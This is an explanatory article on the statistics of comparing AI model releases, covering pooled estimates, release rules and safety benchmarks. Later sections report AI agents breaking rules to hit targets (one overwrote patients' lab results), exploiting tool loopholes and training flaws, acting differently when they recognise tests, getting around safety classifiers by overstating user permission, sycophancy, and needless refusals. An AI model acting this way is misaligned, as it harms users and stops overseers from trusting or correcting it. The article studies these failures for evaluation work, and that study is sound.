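Multiplying together the results of separately analysed periods makes the combined estimate look too certain, because each result already includes the prior. With four periods, the prior is counted four times. In their language test, Jewsbury and colleagues correct this by removing the prior from each period's result and then putting a single one back.

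A long series makes τ much easier to estimate. Three instruments and one change give two independent differences between instruments, while five instruments over ten releases give 36, whose sizes can show whether a τ of 3 was reasonable. The slopes can also be estimated if one is fixed to set the unit. If the human acceptance rate consistently moves half as far as the suite's score, the model can estimate that ratio instead of assuming that a point means the same on both.

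### Checking the combined trend

The simplest check is to leave out one instrument at a time and pool the rest:

| Left out | Pooled change, τ = 0 | Probability of improvement | Pooled change, τ = 3 | Probability of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +2.1 ± 1.4 | 93% | +1.0 ± 2.5 | 65% |
| Automated grader | +2.5 ± 1.5 | 95% | +1.6 ± 2.9 | 71% |
| Human raters | +2.5 ± 1.5 | 95% | +1.7 ± 2.8 | 73% |
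| Benchmark suite | −1.6 ± 3.1 | 31% | −1.6 ± 3.8 | 34% |

All the evidence for improvement comes from the suite, where leaked questions could still explain the gain. Before announcing progress, this developer should spend its money on newly written questions for the suite rather than on more ratings.

Next, the evaluator varies the priors. Averaging over τ with a half-normal prior gives an 88% probability of improvement at a scale of 1, 76% at a scale of 3 and 70% at a scale of 6. All three favour improvement and none is near certainty, so the conclusion "probably slightly better" doesn't depend on the exact prior, though a claim of 93% would. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues repeated their analysis with much wider, much narrower and differently shaped priors and found similar results, but having thousands of polls made this easier.

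The evaluator can also hide a result and check whether the model predicts it. With τ = 3, the model uses the suite and grader results to predict that the raters' measured change will lie between −10 and +14 points. The actual change of −2 is well within that range, but almost any other result would have been too, so this is a weak test for one pair of releases. The test is much stronger over a long series, because about 95% of the hidden results should fall within their 95% intervals. If only 80% do, the model's error bars are too narrow.

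Finally, the evaluator can test whether the method recovers a known trend from simulated data. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues generated artificial polls with no shared error. Their model estimated a shared error of 0.2 points, which is close enough to zero to make the 2 points in the real data credible. Katoch and colleagues simulated 30 models with known abilities and six ways of scheduling comparisons between them. Their corrected model generally recovered the true order from fewer comparisons than plain win rates or average scores did.

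Simulations are particularly useful for measuring the effect of a wrong assumption. Suppose the true average change is zero and τ is 3, but the developer pools the example's three instruments with τ = 0. The 95% interval would contain the true change in only 67% of simulated releases. In 23% of simulated releases, rather than the expected 7%, the developer would calculate a probability of improvement of at least 93% for a model that hadn't improved.

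A shared error is also worth simulating, by adding 2 points to all three of release 4's scores. The pooled change and every row of the leave-one-out table rise by 2 points, while Q doesn't change. The hidden-result check doesn't detect the error either, because the prediction and the result move together. Only an anchor outside the three instruments would reveal it.

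## When should the signals be reported separately?

Pooling assumes that every instrument measures the same quantity. If the suite measures reasoning and the human raters respond mostly to writing, the pooled gain of 2.1 points estimates neither reasoning nor writing, and more data would make it more precise without correcting this. The alternative to a single index is a profile, a short list of separate results.

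The best argument for an index is that people need a single number to act on. A customer picks one model, a forecaster needs one series to extend, and a safety policy that requires extra safeguards above a threshold works only if everyone can tell whether a model has crossed it. Scores on different benchmarks are also so strongly correlated that one number captures much of the information in them. And an index with weights fixed in advance stops developers from choosing their evidence. If a model hasn't changed and its developer tests nine independent scores at the 5% level, there is a 20% chance that at least one will show a significant gain the developer could announce.

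The best argument for reporting a profile of separate scores is that every index depends on someone's choice of weights, and a law firm and a counselling service would weight abilities differently. A loss that matters a great deal to one of them can be hidden by the average, and an engineer who sees only the average doesn't know what to repair. Readers can apply their own weights to a profile, but they can't recover the separate scores from an index. This is a strong reason for a published evaluation to give the profile and to add an index only if its weights were chosen beforehand. A safety threshold should depend on the specific dangerous ability rather than a general average.

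### One quantity or two?

Two noisy measures of one thing disagree, and so do two accurate measures of different things. Correlations across models help to tell these cases apart, because noise weakens a correlation by a predictable amount:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

If two measures of the same quantity have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, their correlation should be about 0.63. An observed correlation of 0.6 is therefore consistent with a single quantity, but an observed correlation of 0.3 implies a true correlation of only 0.47, so the instruments measure partly different things.

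For a trend, the evaluator should correlate the signals' changes from one release to the next, because votes and benchmarks in RSI Arena agreed fairly well on how the models compared but not on their improvement. The formula should then use the reliabilities of the changes, which are usually lower than those of the scores.

A low correlation still leaves open whether the instruments differ in content or in method. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods each, then comparing the correlations. Suppose human raters and an automated grader each mark both correctness and tone across many releases. These invented correlations between changes illustrate the two possible outcomes:

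| Scores compared | Disagreement follows content | Disagreement follows the type of instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different methods (correctness by raters and by grader) | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Different traits, same method (correctness and tone, both by grader) | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Different traits, different methods | 0.10 | 0.10 |

When disagreement between results depends on what is being graded, correctness and tone scores move separately no matter who grades them, and the evaluator should report them separately. When it depends on the type of instrument, the grader's correctness and tone scores move together. The evaluator should then correct the grader first, because reporting the scores as two findings would present one bias twice.

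In the main invented example, the suite and the raters differ in both content and method, so it is unclear which difference explains their 5-point gap. The developer could have the raters and the grader mark correctness and tone separately on the same answers from both releases. If both find that correctness rose and tone fell, release 4 probably improved in correctness and got worse in tone. If the raters' marks fall on both qualities while the grader's rise on both, the difference in method is the more likely cause of the gap.

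### How weights change a ranking

Here are weighted averages of the suite's scores (77% and 80%) and the raters' scores (62% and 60%), ignoring their error bars:

| Weight of suite / raters | Release 3 | Release 4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 30% | 72.5 | 74.0 | Release 4 |
| 50% / 50% | 69.5 | 70.0 | Release 4 |
| 30% / 70% | 66.5 | 66.0 | Release 3 |

Release 4 leads only if the suite gets more than 40% of the weight, and the data can't settle what the weight should be.

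Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, criticised ranking models by their mean score and proposed voting rules instead. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, then found a problem that affects both approaches. For seven benchmarks that average scores from several tasks, they first calculated the effect of replacing part of a task's answer key with random labels. This pulls every model's score on the task toward chance by the same proportion. The models keep their order on that task, but the gaps between them shrink, so the task counts for less in the average. They used a program to search for the mixture of random labels that changed the overall ranking most.

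The more model rankings differed across a benchmark's tasks, the more the overall ranking could change (a correlation of 0.96). On OpenLLM, which mixes common sense, science and mathematics, 54% of all pairs of models could swap places, compared with 11% on GLUE, whose language tasks resemble one another. These figures are worst cases, which allow nearly all of a task's labels to be made random. When at least half of each task had to stay intact, the figure for OpenLLM fell to 13%.

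Zhang and Hardt also studied eleven benchmarks that use only each task's ranking and score a model by how often it beats the others. Adding weaker models to these benchmarks could change the order of the leaders. In one of their examples, models A, B and C are ranked on nine tasks, and A and B tie with 10 wins each out of 18 comparisons. A fourth model is then added. B beats it on all nine tasks and A beats it on six, so B now leads A by 19 wins to 16, although A, B and C keep the same order on every task. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more candidates can always avoid this and also meet a few other reasonable conditions.

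A benchmark made of one task copied a hundred times would give a perfectly stable ranking, but the copies would add no information. An unstable ranking is often a sign that the tasks measure different things, which is a reason to publish their results separately. Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024), a software package based on this research, calculates diversity and sensitivity for other benchmarks.

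In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) asked when a single ranking is defensible. They used results on the 57 subjects of MMLU and gave each metric one vote on every pair of models. On formal logic, voting by accuracy, running time and answer length produced a cycle in which GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4. They searched through combinations of models and metrics and found such a cycle in 51 of the subjects.

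Cycles were less common in ordinary comparisons. Three accuracy metrics always produced a consistent order, while one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics did so 81% of the time. But the accuracy metrics were slight variants of one check for a matching answer, so they were likely to agree. When there is a cycle and no model beats all the others, Gordienko and colleagues recommend a shortlist, the smallest group in which every member beats every model outside it. Cycles can arise only in a series of three or more releases.

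### A decline that the average hid

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) tested how 49 models from eight families, released over 24 months, respond to people in distress. A language model played the distressed person in a three-turn conversation, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the replies from 1 to 10 on nine qualities, including advice restraint, the ability to listen without rushing to offer solutions.

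Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, advice restraint fell by 2.44 points on 26 shared scenarios (95% interval 1.67 to 3.17), while the average of the nine qualities fell by only 0.32. The average fell less mainly because a 2.44-point drop in one of nine qualities lowers it by only 0.27, and the changes in the other eight nearly cancelled out. GPT-5 could still show restraint when prompted, as its restraint score rose by 3.46 points with an added instruction to listen and not advise unless asked.

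The researchers had not chosen advice restraint in advance, but the drop was still unlikely to be chance (p < 0.005) after accounting for their search through all the qualities and version changes. The size of the drop is much less certain. Claude rated GPT-5's ordinary replies 5.9 on average, while two other language models rated the same replies between 8.1 and 8.5.

These judges are also all language models. On real support conversations between people, Claude's scores correlated at 0.75 to 0.85 with those of three other language models, but the automated scores correlated at only about 0.40 with the participants' own ratings. By Campbell and Fiske's test, this suggests that some of the agreement comes from the shared method. For another quality, whether a model contradicts itself, two judges apparently applied the scale in opposite directions. Of 222 conversations that Claude scored at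 8 or above, GPT-5.4 scored 218 below 3. An average over all nine qualities would have hidden that fault too.

Separate scores are noisier than an average, so some apparent declines are false. An earlier draft of the study reported that advice restraint fell 0.63 points from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, based on only four shared scenarios. A retest on 30 scenarios found a rise of 0.30, with an interval from −0.13 to +0.75.

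Results from only 30 cases can also mislead. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it*, Claude Opus 5 rejected 23 of 30 impossible problems and Opus 4.8 rejected 7. When the researchers repeated the test about a day later, Opus 5 rejected 12 and Opus 4.8 rejected 9. A surprising change in one part of a profile needs to be retested before it is announced.

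### Rules that forbid trade-offs

An average is compensatory, meaning that a gain on one result can offset a loss on another. A non-compensatory rule sets a minimum for each result. Driving tests work this way, since perfect parking doesn't make up for running a red light. In *From Proxy Learning to Driving Decisions*, Wu (2026) proposes such a rule for self-driving software after finding total scores that matched to three digits even though several critical components had got worse.

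The rule also has to allow for noise. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, a paper from late August, compare three ways of deciding whether to replace a model. Each is applied to every slice, a part of the test such as one language or one group of customers. In the table, d is the measured change on a slice, SE its standard error and ε the largest loss the developer will tolerate. The last column is for a model that is truly 20 points worse, with a tolerance of 5 points and a standard error of 10:

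| Rule | Release the new model if | Probability of releasing the worse model |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | d ≥ −ε | 0.067 |
| No detected harm | d + 1.645 × SE ≥ −ε | 0.558 |
| Non-inferiority | d − 1.645 × SE ≥ −ε | 0.00083 |

Under the no-detected-harm rule, the developer releases the model unless the measured loss exceeds 21.45 points, and a model that is truly 20 points worse passes more than half the time. The non-inferiority rule requires a measured gain of at least 11.45 points, which such a model almost never achieves. The no-detected-harm rule also rewards poor testing, because a larger standard error raises the measured loss it allows.

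In the invented example, suppose the developer tolerates a loss of 3 points. The suite's change of +3.0 ± 1.57 passes the non-inferiority rule, since its lower limit is +0.4. The raters' change of −2.0 ± 4.6 passes the no-detected-harm rule but fails non-inferiority, because its lower limit is −9.6. The developer therefore can't certify release 4, even though the pooled analysis with τ = 0 gave a 93% probability of improvement. If the true acceptance rate had not changed, the developer would need about 5,800 rated prompts per release, instead of 400, for an 80% chance of passing the non-inferiority rule on the raters' results.

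Testing many slices makes the choice of rule more important. With 32 independent slices and a 5% test for harm on each, an unchanged model would set off at least one false alarm 81% of the time. Developers usually respond by making each test stricter, which lets more real harm through. Zhang, Wu and Qian simulated this with 512 test items per slice. The harmful model was just beyond the tolerance on one slice, and the safe model was slightly better than the old one on all of them:

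| Number of slices | Harmful model released, no detected harm | Harmful model released, non-inferiority | Safe model released, non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7% | 2.9% | 96.0% |
| 8 | 98.9% | 2.6% | 69.4% |
| 32 | 99.7% | 2.6% | 23.9% |

The non-inferiority rule needs no correction for the number of slices. To pass, a harmful model has to pass on the slice where it is worse, and the chance of that is at most 5% however many other slices there are. But a good model also has to pass on every slice, so failing any one of them blocks it. With 32 slices, the rule blocked the safe model 76% of the time. With 2,048 items per slice, the safe model passed in practically every trial.

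Small slices can make certification impossible. In a trial on handwritten digits, with about 36 test images per digit, Zhang, Wu and Qian could not certify any of ten proposed updates, even in the five runs where further training had raised overall accuracy. Their formula needs about 6,658 items per slice to bring the margin of error below 3 points, because it assumes only the range of the scores. If only a tenth of the answers change between right and wrong, the ordinary paired formula needs about 300, though it is only approximate. A developer can also reduce the number of items needed by limiting the rule to a few slices where a loss would do real damage, as long as it chooses them before seeing the results.

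The 5% guarantee covers one candidate tested once. When the researchers simulated testing 100 candidates, all slightly beyond the tolerance, and released any that passed, at least one harmful model passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. Tolerated losses also add up. If each release may lose 3 points, five releases could lose 15 without breaking the rule, so the developer should also compare each new release with a fixed earlier one.

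## What makes safety trends hard to reconcile?

Even a carefully matched safety comparison can leave it unclear whether a release is safer than the one before it. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) introduces ODCV-Bench, a set of 40 scenarios in which an AI agent can reach a performance target by breaking a rule. In one, the agent has to invite 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial but finds only 30. MiniMax M2.7 overwrote the laboratory results of 25 others, reasoning that those results might be data entry errors.

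Each scenario has two versions, one that demands the target and one that only encourages it. Four language models score every run from 0 to 5, and a median of 3 or more counts as a violation. Li and colleagues compared current models from nine product families with their predecessors:

| Family | Violation rate | Change in points (95% interval) | Change in average severity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
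| Grok 4.1 → 4.20 | 40.0% → 62.8% | +22.8 (+11.3 to +34.8) | +1.01 (+0.59 to +1.45) |
| GPT-5.1 → 5.5 | 6.3% → 21.2% | +14.9 (+4.9 to +26.2) | +0.33 (−0.04 to +0.74) |
| Qwen, small | 39.2% → 43.8% | +4.5 (−11.8 to +21.2) | −0.09 (−0.66 to +0.49) |
| Kimi K2 → K2.6 | 32.5% → 33.8% | +1.2 (−11.2 to +15.0) | −0.13 (−0.61 to +0.36) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.7 | 1.3% → 0.0% | −1.3 (−3.9 to 0.0) | −0.06 (−0.19 to +0.02) |
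| GLM 4.6 → 5.1 | 30.4% → 25.0% | −5.4 (−20.0 to +9.3) | −1.04 (−1.48 to −0.59) |
| MiniMax M2 → M2.7 | 42.5% → 35.9% | −6.6 (−15.0 to +1.8) | −0.32 (−0.58 to −0.07) |
| Qwen, large | 35.4% → 28.8% | −6.7 (−22.3 to +9.6) | −0.31 (−0.88 to +0.28) |
| Gemini Pro 3.0 → 3.1 | 55.6% → 43.8% | −11.8 (−26.0 to +2.3) | −0.52 (−0.97 to −0.08) |

The violation rate fell in five successors and rose in four, but only the rises for Grok and GPT are clearly larger than noise. Average severity comes from the same scores, yet it clearly worsened in one family and clearly improved in three. GLM's average severity halved while its violation rate hardly changed, probably because many runs that had been careless, but not enough to count as violations, became clean.

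The size of the rise in violation rate from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 also depends on the judges. GPT-5.5 was one of the four judges, and the researchers excluded its verdicts on its own runs, so its rate is based on three judges and GPT-5.1's on four. With all four, GPT-5.5's violation rate would be 17.5%, and the rise would be 11 percentage points instead of 15. No person checked the judges' scores.

### Safety suites measure different things

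ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent cheats under pressure, while other suites test whether a chatbot answers harmful requests or repeats social stereotypes. A model can do well on one suite and badly on another. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) tested 26 small open models (up to 4 billion parameters) on five suites. Gemma 2 2B did well on HarmBench (400 harmful requests), AirBench (5,694 prompts based on regulations and company policies) and BBQ (multiple-choice questions about social bias). But a Llama 3.2 model came first on Simple Safety Tests, which has 100 plainly dangerous requests.

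Some of the disagreement comes from how ambiguous answers are scored. An automated grader gave each answer 0 if it was harmful, 0.5 if ambiguous and 1 if safe. On HarmBench, 55% of the verdicts for 16 of the models were ambiguous, compared with 6% on Simple Safety Tests. Shaik and colleagues recalculated the rankings with other values for ambiguous answers, or without those answers. A model's best and worst positions differed by an average of 7.4 places on HarmBench and less than one place on Simple Safety Tests. Larger models get far fewer ambiguous verdicts, so this problem mainly affects small or old ones.

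Small differences in a scenario can affect results as much as the choice of suite. In two ODCV-Bench scenarios, the agent must check whether experimental data pass a statistical threshold and then write a report. Violations occurred in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when it was for renewing a research grant.

Refusing more requests raises some safety scores and lowers others. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that XSTest, which evaluators cite alongside suites of harmful requests, has 250 safe prompts that measure needless refusals. Suppose release 3 refuses 95% of harmful requests and 4% of harmless ones, while release 4 refuses 98% and 12%. Release 4 does better on HarmBench, which tests harmful requests, and worse on XSTest. If 100 in every 100,000 requests are harmful, release 4 answers 3 fewer harmful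 requests and refuses about 8,000 more harmless ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much damage the three answers would do.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports similarly mixed results. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. But it rarely refused harmless requests, and on one external test it resisted malicious instructions hidden in its source material better than any earlier Claude model. On Anthropic's automated audit of misaligned behaviour, it did better than Mythos 5 and slightly worse than Opus 5, so whether the trend is improving depends on which model counts as the predecessor.

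The trend can also depend on which product is tested. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the card, the share of safe responses in long conversations about biological weapons fell from 94% for Fable 5 to 73% for Fable 5.1 when testers used the developer interface. On Anthropic's website, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, the share fell only from 92% to 89%.

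### Serious failures are rare

A test often finds no serious failures at all, which doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the n prompts are independent,

probability of no failures = (1 − p)ⁿ

When a model has no failures in n prompts, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is the rate at which the probability of seeing no failures would be 5%. This limit is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Kaur calculates that a model with no failures on it could still fail up to 0.57% of the time, or once in 174 requests.

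A test that finds no failures is good evidence against common failures, but it can easily miss rare ones. If a model fails on 1% of prompts, a test of 299 prompts has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. If the model fails on one prompt in 1,000, AdvBench will find no failures 59% of the time, and that rises to 95% if it fails on one in 10,000.

Detecting a trend is even harder. If the failure rate rises fivefold between releases, from 0.05% to 0.25%, both releases will still get perfect AdvBench scores about one time in five. Kaur finds that an evaluator needs about 4,670 prompts per release, nine times as many as AdvBench has, for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

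These figures assume independent prompts, but safety suites often contain many variants of one request, which raises the design effect. Kaur advises modelling the grouping directly, because the effective sample size is only a rough guide for rare events. For about 520 prompts in 21 groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within groups, such a model raises the upper limit from 0.57% to about 1.2%. If the prompts in each group always succeeded or failed together, the limit would be 13%.

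Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs on ODCV-Bench, which tested two versions of each of 40 scenarios. Li and colleagues treated the runs as 40 cases because the two versions are so alike. With that sample, the two-sided 95% interval for the model's violation rate extends up to 8.8%. Its predecessor had only one violation, so the data can't show whether Opus 4.7 is safer.

An evaluator also needs to know what the published rate measures. Kaur cites the Claude 2 model card, in which Anthropic reported harmful results on 4 of 328 prompts after sampling five answers to each. Users receive one answer at a time, but the card doesn't include the number of harmful answers, so the rate per answer is unknown.

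For very rare failures, Kaur recommends improving the attacks rather than adding more prompts. Suppose a team of experts can make an unsafe model fail in 90% of its campaigns and an acceptably safe one in 10%. One unsuccessful campaign is then as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure, if those prompts are used to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. The evaluator has to know both of the team's success rates to use this method. Measuring the rate for unsafe models requires a reference model that is known to be unsafe, and few developers report such a measurement.

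### A model may recognise the test

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its failure rate can fall because it became safer or because it became better at spotting tests. Suppose releases 3 and 4 both fail 10% of the time when they don't recognise a test and 2% of the time when they do. Release 3 recognises 20% of the tests and release 4 recognises 60%:

release 3: 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.4%

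release 4: 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.2%

The measured failure rate falls by 3.2 points even though the two releases would behave the same in ordinary use. With 1,000 independent prompts per release, the 95% interval for the fall runs from 1.0 to 5.4 points. With 100,000, it runs from 3.0 to 3.4. Adding prompts narrows the interval around the wrong value, because release 4 still recognises more of them as tests than the other release does.

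Unrepresentative prompts cause the same problem even when the model doesn't recognize that it is being tested. Kaur points out that finding no failures in a test doesn't bound the failure rate in real use unless the test prompts resemble real requests. Prompts within AdvBench and HarmBench were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real chatbot queries. However, those queries came from ordinary users, and the benchmarks may be closer to what attackers write.

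Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, describe how the UK AI Security Institute measures recognition. Its researchers placed four models in a simulated AI company and asked them to help with safety research that they could secretly sabotage. They then measured recognition in two ways:

- For unprompted recognition, a language model searched the transcripts for remarks about being tested.
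- For prompted recognition, the researchers showed a model transcripts from the tests and from the institute's own everyday use of Claude, and asked which were tests.

A model that mentions tests less often than another may recognise them just as well. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases, while a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in only 17.1%. Yet the Opus preview was 2 to 3 points more accurate at identifying tests in some settings and about as accurate in the others. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning, so its result isn't comparable with the others.

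Souly and colleagues also separated suspicion caused by the simulated environment from suspicion caused by the task. When they ran ordinary coding tasks in the simulation, even the best model could tell the results from real use only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The sabotage scenarios were much easier to recognise, because real users rarely assign such sensitive work. A more realistic simulation can remove clues such as implausible files, but the requests themselves would still be unusual.

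The researchers found no confirmed sabotage by any of the models. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but all the ones people reviewed were false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus preview also refused many of the tasks, so they had no opportunity to sabotage those tasks.

Anthropic's system cards report that models in several releases recognised when they were being tested. Willison (2025) quotes the October 2025 card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic withheld the full results of one suite of extreme scenarios. Haiku had often remarked that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in real situations. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures but also remarked on being tested significantly more than earlier models, so some of the improvement could come from recognising the tests. Anthropic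 also found that Mythos 5 didn't always say when it was aware of being tested.

Searching a model's reasoning for such remarks may become less useful. Of the models Anthropic has tested, Mythos 5.1 is among the best at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. The company considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Recognising a test could also make a model look worse. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026), models that were told they were serving real users still judged 15% to 55% of the conversations to be tests. Versions trained to reason at length did so more often. Baek and colleagues suggest that some models misbehave in tests because safety researchers seem to want them to. If so, a release that recognises more tests could have a higher failure rate without being less safe. Their evidence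 is indirect, but it means evaluators can't simply assume that recognising tests lowers the failure rate and adjust for it.

Evaluators can run each release on a more realistic and a less realistic version of the same scenarios. If release 4's failure rate changes much more between the two versions than release 3's, models' recognition that they are being tested probably affects the trend.

### Capability can raise a safety score

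In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues used the word "safetywashing" for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. They found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with general capability, so a developer could report safety progress just by training a stronger model.

Shaik and colleagues found a related problem in small models. Ambiguous verdicts were more common when answers were less fluent or strayed from the prompt. Using measures of the prompts, the answers and the models, they could predict which verdicts would be ambiguous for models they had not used to build the predictor, with an accuracy of about 80%. This invented example shows how a more fluent release can get a better safety score while giving more harmful answers:

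| | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 20% | 35% |
| Ambiguous answers | 60% | 10% |
| Safe answers | 20% | 55% |
| Score if ambiguous answers count as half safe | 50% | 60% |
| Score if ambiguous answers count as safe | 80% | 65% |

Most of the older release's answers are too confused to be dangerous or clearly safe. The newer release interprets the requests correctly, so it refuses more of them and also complies with more. The usual score rises by 10 points, while a score that counts confused answers as safe falls by 15.

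Failing to follow instructions can also look like unsafe behaviour. A small DeepSeek model scored near zero on BBQ, the bias test, because it often began with a word such as "Okay" where the marking program expected A, B or C. A later version that gave the letter would appear much less biased even if its underlying bias hadn't changed.

Greater capability can also lower a safety score. On ODCV-Bench, gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open models, committed violations in 10 cases where the smaller one did not, while the reverse was true in only 4. The larger model more often read the source code of its tools and found loopholes to exploit. In the Qwen 3.6 family, however, the larger model was safer in 13 cases and less safe in 1.

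An evaluator can compare a release's safety score with the score expected of a model of equal capability. A rise beyond that expected score is better evidence of safety work than a rise in the raw score. But this adjustment can remove real improvements, because a more capable model may refuse a dangerous request because it understands the request better. Users benefit from the refusal whatever caused it, so the evaluator should report the score with and without the adjustment.

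### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a release for which different assessments gave conflicting results and the company relied on the wrong ones. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

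Before OpenAI launched the update, its benchmark results generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. But some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. The company launched the update because the trial users liked it. Within two days it concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version.

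The user trial was a poor check on whether the model had become too agreeable. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, and it initially judged that this had probably made the model more agreeable. The trial also measured user approval, so it shared the bias in training, and a larger trial would only have shown more precisely that people liked being agreed with. A pooled estimate would have given the testers' comments little or no weight because they came from a few people and had no score.

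OpenAI has since promised to block launches over such concerns even when the measurements look good. The case doesn't show how often blocking a launch will be the right decision, because the account doesn't include how many good updates had also felt slightly off to someone. A developer can find out by recording testers' objections before every launch and comparing them with what happens afterwards. When testers object, the developer can also turn their vague impression into a specific test, such as how often the model endorses a plainly bad plan, and run it on both releases.

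### What incident reports can add

Reports from deployment can reveal failures that tests miss, because they cover real users and tasks, and far more interactions than any test. While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. A 520-prompt test would probably miss a failure that rare, even if its prompts were perfectly realistic.

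Incidents can also change an evaluator's confidence in the tests. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, even though Mythos 5.1 had done better than Mythos 5 on the automated audit. The audit has known gaps, including very long tasks and work with several agents. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, an Opus model that had learned to exploit flaws in its training tasks still passed Anthropic's automated assessment, with a slightly better overall score.

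But a count of incidents is another instrument with errors of its own:

expected reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures that someone detects and reports

Here is an invented case in which the failure rate halves and the number of reports triples:

| | Release 3 | Release 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10 million | 30 million |
| True failure rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Failures | 100 | 150 |
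| Share detected and reported | 20% | 40% |
| Reports | 20 | 60 |
| Reports per million uses | 2 | 2 |

Dividing incident counts by usage removes the false rise but still hides the improvement, because better monitoring catches a larger share of release 4's incidents. If a newer model is better at avoiding detection, the rate can instead make it look safer than it is. A new release has also usually been in use for less time, which may be the only reason it has few recorded incidents. If users give release 4 harder or more sensitive work, its failure rate can rise even if it would do better than release 3 on the same tasks.

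If a developer kept comparable log samples from both releases, it can correct for part of the effect of changes to its monitor by running the current version over both sets. It can also estimate the monitor's detection rate by planting known violations in the logs and counting how many the monitor catches, although planted violations may be easier to find than real ones.

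## Is AI progress speeding up, and why do the measures differ?

In April 2026, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. In October, Google DeepMind reported that its own models were improving at a steady pace. In November, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

Acceleration is harder to measure than improvement, because it is a difference between two changes. For three equally spaced releases with scores y₁, y₂ and y₃,

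acceleration = (y₃ − y₂) − (y₂ − y₁) = y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁

If each score has an independent standard error of 1 point, the change between two releases has a standard error of √2, or about 1.4 points. The acceleration, which is the difference between two consecutive changes, has a standard error of √(1 + 4 + 1), or about 2.4 points. Trend data can help show whether progress sped up, but explaining why requires other evidence.

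### How fast are time horizons growing?

METR describes its best-known measure, the time horizon, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times skilled professionals as they complete most of a set of more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

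In the paper that introduced the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Steady doubling counts as a constant pace, and acceleration means that the doubling time gets shorter. According to Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, it was about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts it at four months, or about 122 days. How much faster that is depends on the period one compares it with:

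| Earlier period | Doubling time | Speed of a four-month doubling relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 210 days | 1.7 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 1.5 times |
| Early to mid-2025 | 135 days | 1.1 times |

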